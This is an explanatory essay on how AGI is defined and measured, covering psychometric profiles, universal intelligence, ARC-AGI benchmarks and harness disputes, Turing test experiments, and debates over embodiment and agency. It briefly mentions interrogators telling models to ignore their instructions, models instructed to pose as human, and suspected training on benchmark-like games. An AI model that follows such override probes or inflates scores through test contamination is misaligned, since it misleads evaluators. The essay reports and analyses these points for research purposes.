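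Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out unfamiliar rules. Two versions of GPT-5 solved about 18% and 10% of them. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average across ten abilities measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely the numbers matched. But he is right more generally that a sum can hide a failure that would be disabling in a person.

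A profile avoids the problem by reporting each ability separately, and *A Definition of AGI* recommends publishing one alongside the total. But anyone who wants to announce that AGI has arrived still needs a cutoff. Beating the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties would be a strict one. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would manage it, since ½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024. Human abilities are related, so the real proportion would be higher, but many intelligent people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty.

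### Using human tests on machines

Repeating a long list of digits backwards tests a person's limited working memory. People with better working memory also tend to reason better, so the result is some evidence of how well they reason. A two-line computer program can do the same task perfectly but can't reason at all. The test is valid for people because performance on it is related to other human abilities, and those relations may not hold in a machine.

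Abilities that go together in people can be separate in an AI system. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, whereas a person who gets full marks in calculus can almost always remember a conversation from yesterday, so nobody giving a mathematics exam needs to check.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates the claims that people make from benchmark scores. A score describes how a system did on a particular set of questions, and getting the same score twice shows only that the score is stable. Researchers need further evidence from AI systems themselves to treat a score as a measure of an underlying ability, or to predict how the system will do at work. Before comparing different families of models, they also need evidence that the questions mean the same thing for each family.

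Aguilera Briones credits the psychometric definition with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so a developer whose model fails at memory cannot quietly remove memory from the test. However, the theory did not determine how to adapt each test for AI or how much weight to give it. The definition also does not state whether a system must act on its own initiative or only perform well when prompted. Breadth here means covering many areas, which is different from coping with new conditions. The AI researcher François Chollet objects more generally that developers can produce skill at a known task by using enough training data.

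Psychologists use "general intelligence" as a technical term. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single factor, *g*, to explain it. One factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in the scores of 39 language models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing.

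Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores. Some of this reflects the models' ages, since newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%, which is still higher than in people. He reports that an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66%, which they interpreted as evidence of general achievement rather than intelligence.

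The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the share of variation among models that the main factor explained, from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to companies specialising their models in different ways. He may be right, but each group contained only seven models. His statistical tests did not confirm a second factor in any group large enough to test.

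Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, because most of the correlations between benchmarks became negative once he removed it, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation among five benchmarks to be close to −0.25 whether or not trade-offs exist. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though the correlations between individual pairs may still mean something, such as the link he found between competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

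Even a very strong general factor on these five benchmarks would be weak evidence about whether a model is AGI, because all five are text tests. None measures sight, hearing, the storage of new memories or the control of a body, so the study cannot show whether a model that is good at mathematics will also do well in any of those areas.

### Models, harnesses and the missing scores for 2026

GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage depends on what counts as part of GPT-5. If a harness saved notes from each conversation to a file and put the relevant ones into the model's input the next day, the combined system might remember the grocery list, even though the model itself had not changed.

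*A Definition of AGI* calls such arrangements "capability contortions". One example is giving a model an enormous input, such as a whole codebase, because it cannot learn the material permanently. Another is attaching a search tool because the model's recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider these inefficient and brittle substitutes for memory, and they doubt that long inputs can support tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

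Burnell and colleagues, who favour testing the whole system, acknowledge that its tools can make a test measure the wrong ability. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test shows how well it searches, not what it remembers. Krakauer is more willing to count tools as part of intelligence. He compares testing a model without them to testing a literate person forbidden to write anything down, and points out that much distinctively human thinking depends on writing, mathematics and institutions.

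Whether to test the model alone or the whole system depends on the purpose of the test. An employer should care about the whole system, since that will do the work. A researcher who wants to know why the system fails on a long project would learn more by testing the model with and without its notes. For a claim about AGI, the whole system seems fairer to judge, but the claim should state which harness was used.

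The newest models have no published scores. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its 57% score is for a 2025 model, not GPT-6 Astra. DeepMind's framework paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones, because many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Google announced the framework in March 2026, it also launched a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to build the missing tests.

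## AGI as the ability to learn new tasks

Definitions based on work or mental abilities measure what a system can already do. Another approach measures how well it learns tasks that nobody prepared it for. By this standard, a system that knows forty languages but can't pick up a new card game might be less intelligent than a child who can.

The case for measuring learning is that developers can give a system almost any particular skill without making it better at anything else. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes two ways to do this. Developers can write their own knowledge into a program, as they did with Deep Blue, or they can train a system on so much data that it has already seen something close to any situation it will meet. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge table of video-game situations and good responses, and plays by looking up the situation most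 like the current one. With unlimited data, it could play any video game well using only this lookup.

OpenAI Five, a system trained on 45,000 years of play, beat top human players at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI opening the system to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

A human chess champion must have learned the game using abilities that could also be used to learn many other subjects. Deep Blue did not learn chess that way, so Chollet attributes the intelligence behind its play to the engineers who built it.

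He accepts that skill is the right measure if the task is all anyone wants from the system. An employer who needs invoices processed has no reason to care how the software learned to do it. But developers cannot foresee every situation a general system will face, so its existing skills only partly show how well it will perform.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, later helped to give this idea a mathematical form. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared many definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

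Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
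- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

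Suppose only two environments exist. In the first, the agent has two buttons, and after the first press it wins a prize each time it switches buttons. The first prize is worth ½, and the value halves every turn. The second is chess, worth 1 for a win. Suppose also that their shortest programs are 3 and 10 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the numbers manageable. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024.

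In the button task, a simple learner guesses on the first turn and knows the rule from then on, so it collects an average of ¼ from the guess and ½ from the later turns, for a total of ¾. This learner can't play chess. A chess computer always wins at chess, but it doesn't learn the button rule and keeps pressing the same button.

| Agent | Reward from buttons | Reward from chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
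| Simple learner | 0.75 | 0 | 0.0938 |
| Chess computer | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Random choices | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Perfect at both | 1 | 1 | 0.1260 |

The learner scores 96 times as much as the chess computer. Legg and Hutter also rank a simple learning program above Deep Blue, because Deep Blue cannot use even trivial patterns outside chess. Random choices beat the chess computer in this example only because there are so few environments. Over the full set of environments, Legg and Hutter expect random behaviour to score lowest among agents that aren't trying to fail.

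The ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, the chess computer would score higher, 1 to 0.75. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is serious because a preference for simple explanations does not obviously justify treating success at simple tasks as better evidence of intelligence.

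An agent has to act to get a score, but it does not need a body. The formula covers only the signals that pass between the agent and its environment, which could be camera images and motor commands or text in both directions. A text-only agent could therefore score well, although a system that only read text and never responded would have no measurable intelligence. An agent could also be bad at controlling a robot and still have a high total score, because robot control is one kind of environment among infinitely many.

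Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test difficult to build. Any such test has to estimate each environment's complexity and try the agent in a limited sample of environments. Legg and Hutter defend the formula as a definition, not a test. They point out that mathematicians can define a random sequence even though no finite number of checks can prove that a sequence is random. They could not say how people would score, but suspected that the result might not be very high, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses.

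### Chollet's definition

Chollet rejects an absolute scale. He thinks that a measure of intelligence only makes sense for a stated range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range researchers can meaningfully study at present. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks within that range. In outline:

intelligence = the average, over all the tasks, of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

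Prior knowledge is whatever the system has before it starts learning the task, and experience is the practice it then gets. Generalising is harder the more the situations in the final test differ from those in practice. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and practise a new game for the same ten hours, the one that then plays better is more intelligent.

A fair comparison between AI and people has to control for prior knowledge. Chollet therefore wants tests that rely only on knowledge psychologists believe is innate in humans: that objects persist and don't pass through each other, that some things act to achieve goals, and the basics of number and geometry. He leaves out innate knowledge about the body, such as the reflex that makes a baby grasp a finger, because he considers it too specific to matter except when building an artificial human body. His definition can apply to a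 robot, with its sensors as input and its motors as output, but it does not require one.

Chollet's definition gives no credit for acquired knowledge in itself. *A Definition of AGI* gives points for general knowledge and for reading and writing, but Chollet argues that a system able to learn efficiently would easily acquire them. His definition would give a low score to a retired judge who is slow to learn new games but has excellent judgement. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, reasonably concludes that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but probably not all of it. Chollet says that other definitions may be valid and that he wanted a useful one. Aguilera Briones says that Chollet's definition, like *A Definition of AGI*, leaves open whether a system must choose its own goals.

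### From puzzles to games

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule is to recolour the largest shape red. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps, and each puzzle takes people about five minutes. The winning team in the 2025 competition scored 24% on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original set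 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026.

Developers may have produced some of this skill in the way Chollet described. A company can have a model write puzzles in the ARC-AGI style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, suspects that this happened, deliberately or not. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt included neither the code nor the benchmark's name. This shows that the model had seen the format in training, but not how much that helped.

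ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do and how to win by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games. They also made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

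A player is efficient if it finishes a level in few actions. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the extra credit for beating the baseline is capped. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing points.

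To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with ten people on each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a stricter rule at launch, based on the second-best of the ten. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person would get.

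### GPT-6 Astra and the harness dispute

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.50%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

The foundation had tested models with a very simple harness because it did not want to credit a model for its users' cleverness. It had good evidence for this worry, since a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

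OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which was that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of dropping it when the record gets too long. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to a sixth.

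According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were unacceptable but that general settings available to every customer were fair. The foundation now publishes results for both arrangements. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs (rounded to the nearest $1,000) for the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish but lets companies' models play over the internet:

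| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but comparing both at maximum effort gives almost the same result. Memory evidently mattered much more than effort, since Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

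The Standard score is better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. The adapter score seems a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move, and the adapter contains no advice about the games. Neither score shows what the model could do if it had to retain what it learned for months.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It developed a shorthand for the rules of each game and used it to plan several moves ahead. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it accepts that this was wrong. However, Astra's best run cost about $340 per game across 55 games, while the human testers earned about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

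A bigger gap between the score and Chollet's definition is that the definition divides by all of a system's relevant experience, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken inside the game. The score therefore leaves out whatever a model learned from similar games in training. The foundation tries to make such training useless by keeping most of the games private and unlike the public ones, but it can't check what companies trained on.

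Results from another set of puzzle games give some reason for doubt. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private benchmark by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on games with common rules but scored below the older model on games that combined rules in unfamiliar ways. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although it doesn't prove that Anthropic did such training. The foundation attributes Opus 5's result to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and the same question arises for Astra.

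ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. The benchmark covers one narrow format, games with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of life. A perfect score is evidence of efficient learning in such games. The foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra passed.

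Taken literally, "any skill a human can" also includes swimming and carpentry. A turn-based game with a handful of keys can't test either, and the designers deliberately removed the need for quick reactions. The foundation's definition therefore seems to require physical skills that none of its tests measure.

### Whether human intelligence is general

All of these comparisons assume that humans are a good example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long denied that they are. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The paper argues that people can learn only some of the tasks that a truly general system could.

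*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities that evolution shaped for survival. It argues that people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. An ordinary computer can beat him easily, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

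Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As Goldfeder and colleagues report his argument, the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Being general in this sense does not require being the best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

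Neither argument settles the matter. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human chess ability is limited, but generality is about how many different things someone can learn. People invented and learned chess even though evolution did not prepare them for it. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet if it allows unlimited time and memory. With enough of both, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that a modern one can, but nobody would have called it generally intelligent.

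Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all learning methods do equally well averaged over every possible problem. Chollet explains that this proves less than it seems to, because the average gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including countless ones with no pattern, and the problems that arise in the actual universe are not like that. He agrees that human intelligence is specialised: people are good at finding a short route between points on a map but very poor at finding the longest one, and they can barely handle puzzles in four dimensions. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for the savannah and can also climb Everest but would die almost anywhere else in the universe. He concludes that "general" should mean about as general as a human, and that AI researchers should measure progress against people.

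Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general" and the human benchmark. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly the AI learns. They admit that this is close to Chollet's definition, so the disagreement is largely about whether to call such a system general. Their proposal is also incomplete because they do not define which tasks are useful.

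Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources does better when it concentrates on one job. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. This is plausible for finished systems, but their definition still seems to require something general behind those systems that could take on either job, whether a single learner or a method for producing specialists. The definition also includes physical tasks such as laundry, since it covers every task that people can do. They criticise Hassabis's description of AGI, which refers to "cognitive" tasks, for apparently leaving out physical ones such as walking.

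## The case that intelligence does not need a body

A person who becomes paralysed can no longer cook or drive, but nobody concludes that they have become less intelligent. This is a better reason to leave physical tasks out of the definition of AGI than the difficulty of building robots to do them. Alan Turing separated physical from intellectual ability in 1950, and in 2026 four academics used a similar argument to claim that language models already have general intelligence.

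### Turing's typed questions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, the Turing test, a machine and a person both claim to be human.

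In Turing's imitation game, typing hides the players' voices and bodies. Turing thought this drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". The players can boast about their strength or looks, but the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

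The line between physical and intellectual abilities is not perfectly sharp, because an interrogator can ask what a room looks like from the doorway or how to tie a shoelace. Turing seems to have noticed this. He guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion bits of memory to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man", because he thought the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions.

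Turing proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes. He did not think this mattered much, and cited Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. He wrote that her education showed that teacher and pupil only need some way to communicate in both directions. But Keller learned language through touch, from a teacher who spelled words into her hand, so her case does not show that a mind can develop without any senses.

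At the end of the paper, Turing suggested two ways to begin building an intelligent machine. Researchers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or give a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both. Both are compatible with the typed test, which is a way to recognise an intelligent machine rather than to build one, so a machine that learned English through cameras could still take the test by teleprinter.

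### The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments whose first results appeared in March 2025. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games.

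Jones and Bergen told all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them background information such as recent news. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could spot a weak imitation. They later ran 396 games of 15 minutes with new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

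The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| System | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
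| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Turing had predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 did better than that even without the persona, as interrogators were right in 64% of games. Turing's figure is a low bar, though, since the online workers identified ELIZA correctly only 73% of the time.

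Most interrogators did not test intelligence the way Turing imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited language style to explain their choices, and ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the models' success to humanlike mistakes, not to the mathematical and logical ability he thinks Turing had in mind. Turing did allow for some mistakes. In his sample dialogue, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets an answer that is wrong by 100.

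Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness instead of measuring intelligence directly. They acknowledge that AI experts, longer conversations or rewards for correct answers might produce different results. The interrogators who did best typed something strange or told the AI to ignore its instructions.

The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.5 is AGI, but it does show that the lack of a body is hard to detect through conversation. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective at telling the models from humans, probably because the models' training text contains so many descriptions of feeling the wind or falling in love.

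### The claim that language models are already AGI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made an early version of the claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, despite inventing citations and making simple arithmetic mistakes, and that people would recognise this decades later. Marcus rejected their claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), comparing it with earlier premature predictions about AI.

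How close a model is to AGI depends largely on which abilities matter most. GPT-4, a model from the same year, could write essays but could not store new memories, and someone could reasonably consider storing memories more important.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, makes a longer case for the same conclusion. Philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks wrote it with data scientist Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist. They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence: the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

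A university article by Erika Johnson explains that they require both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. They list four things that general intelligence does not require:

- perfection, since even experts make mistakes in their own fields;
- mastery of every subject, which no individual person has;
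- a humanlike way of thinking, since the human brain is only one possible design;
- abilities beyond those of humans, which would be superintelligence.

They then consider three levels of evidence. The first is literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second is expert performance, which includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels and that the third isn't necessary, because very few people reach it.

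Chen and his co-authors want to judge machines by their performance, as people judge one another. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they explain that people infer understanding from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside one another's heads. They do not think any single test is decisive.

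They also reply to the objection that language models need far more examples than children do, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. This is true of chess skill, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner would be more intelligent.

They reply that people demand a body only of AI. Most people would attribute intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

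### Motor control as a human ability

Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks that this reply conflicts with their definition. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks humans do, and controlling a body is one of them, an alien without a body might be intelligent but would not have AGI. He also finds it odd that they call the demand for a body "an anthropocentric bias" when their definition uses humans as the standard.

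He is right about the accusation of bias. The best reply to the rest of his objection is that the definition says "almost all", and cases like Hawking's give an independent reason to make motor control one of the exceptions, because requiring it would deny general intelligence to people who plainly have it.

But a similar case could justify dropping almost any single ability. Some intelligent people can't see, some can't hear, and some can't form new memories. A system that lacked all three abilities would be unlike any of those people, and it would be hard to say that it could do almost all human cognitive tasks. Chen and his co-authors can therefore defend leaving out motor control, but they would need a further argument for each other ability they left out.

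*Turing cycles*, a philosophical blog post about their article, objects to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so current AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. It also criticises the switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people associate with superintelligence or science-fiction robots. The objection seems fair, and it applies equally to critics who say that AGI has not arrived but don't specify which abilities are missing.

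### Hawking's body and the possibility of a pure thinker

Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that Hawking was an embodied human who pursued his own goals, with some technological help. Hawking could walk and speak as a young man, and he could see and hear throughout his career. His case shows that general intelligence can survive the loss of most movement, but not that a mind could become generally intelligent without ever having had a body.

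A defender can answer that a definition of AGI concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. If two systems can solve the same range of unfamiliar problems equally well, it would be strange to call only one of them generally intelligent because it once had a body. This answer works as long as the systems have the same abilities. Whether a system without a body could acquire those abilities is a separate, empirical question.

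The other two examples don't fully avoid the problem. An alien with a radio presumably has a body somewhere. In the usual thought experiment, the brain in a vat receives signals from a computer that imitates a body and its surroundings, so it has something very like sensory experience.

The philosopher David Chalmers goes further in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), arguing that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that can think without any ability to sense. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself prove that it cannot think. The idea is easiest to accept for mathematics, since a being that had never seen or touched anything might still prove that there is no largest prime number.

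This is not enough to show that language models are AGI. A being that could think only about numbers would not have general intelligence. To think about rivers and kitchens too, it would need internal states that are about those things, and how it could come to have them is known as the symbol grounding problem. Chalmers's conclusion is also about what is possible, so it cannot show that any existing model thinks.

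Conner suggests that the real reason for requiring a body is that general intelligence involves receiving feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. This is more plausible than requiring limbs, and it isn't biased towards humans. But a software agent also adapts to feedback when it repairs its own faulty program. Conner's argument therefore supports requiring interaction with something, which need not be physical.

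Legal philosopher Brian Leiter raises a related worry about learning from text in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on his blog, Leiter Reports. He says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges sometimes decide for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions never encounters those reasons. One commenter replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The comparison with law students supports the reply, because they have bodies but still have the same gap in their knowledge, since they lack experience of how courts work.

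### The lookup table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on both blogs to judging intelligence by performance. In principle, a large enough table could list a good reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that only looked up the replies would perform perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent.

The table would be too large to build. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^429 possible messages of that length. Most are gibberish, but if ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, a common rough estimate, about 10^90 are plausible English. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, too few to store a separate reply to each of these messages, even if every conversation ended after one message.

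Maudlin considers the size irrelevant to his point that good performance and intelligence are different things. He is right that they differ, so performance cannot be the definition of intelligence, but it can still be evidence of it. A model that fits in a data centre can't be storing a separate reply to every conversation, so it must be producing many of its replies in a way that takes less storage. Maudlin cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can perform well without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

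His better argument is about evidence. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers from an unaided person are strong evidence of intelligence because people know roughly what kind of being produced them. The same answers from a language model are weaker evidence because engineers built it to produce such answers. This seems correct, and it is a reason to study what happens inside the models as well as their answers. But it doesn't justify requiring a body, because a lookup table could in principle control a robot too.

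### Agency as part of generality

Chen and his co-authors accept that current models don't form independent goals or act without a prompt. They compare these models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but speaks only when asked a question. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence does not require autonomy.

A commenter at Leiter Reports replied that a generally intelligent system would also have to work out what was worth doing, because nobody has specified the task in a new and open-ended situation. If a person always does this for the system, the commenter argued, the general intelligence belongs to the person. The oracle is also a poor comparison, since the Greeks believed that a god with his own purposes spoke through it.

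Another commenter answered that reasoning models already set their own subgoals and return to them after reaching a dead end. Companies have commercial and safety reasons not to let models choose their final goals, and researchers have built experimental systems that generate their own. On this view, the lack of independent goals is mostly a design choice.

Under most definitions of AGI, a system probably needs to choose only its subgoals, not its final goals. An architect who designs only what clients commission still has to solve problems the clients never thought of, and nobody attributes the architect's intelligence to the clients. A system that needed a person to choose every step would be much less general, and it would also fail the OpenAI Charter's requirement to be "highly autonomous". Even if AGI must choose its own final goals, a software agent could in principle do so without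 a body.

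## The case that understanding needs contact with the world

People who deny that a text-only system understands what it writes may be making either of two claims. The first is that a word or an internal state is about coffee only if something links it to actual coffee. The second is that thinking is partly an activity of the body. Someone who accepts only the first claim could still expect a computer with a camera to think perfectly well, while someone who accepts the second would expect it to need much more than a camera.

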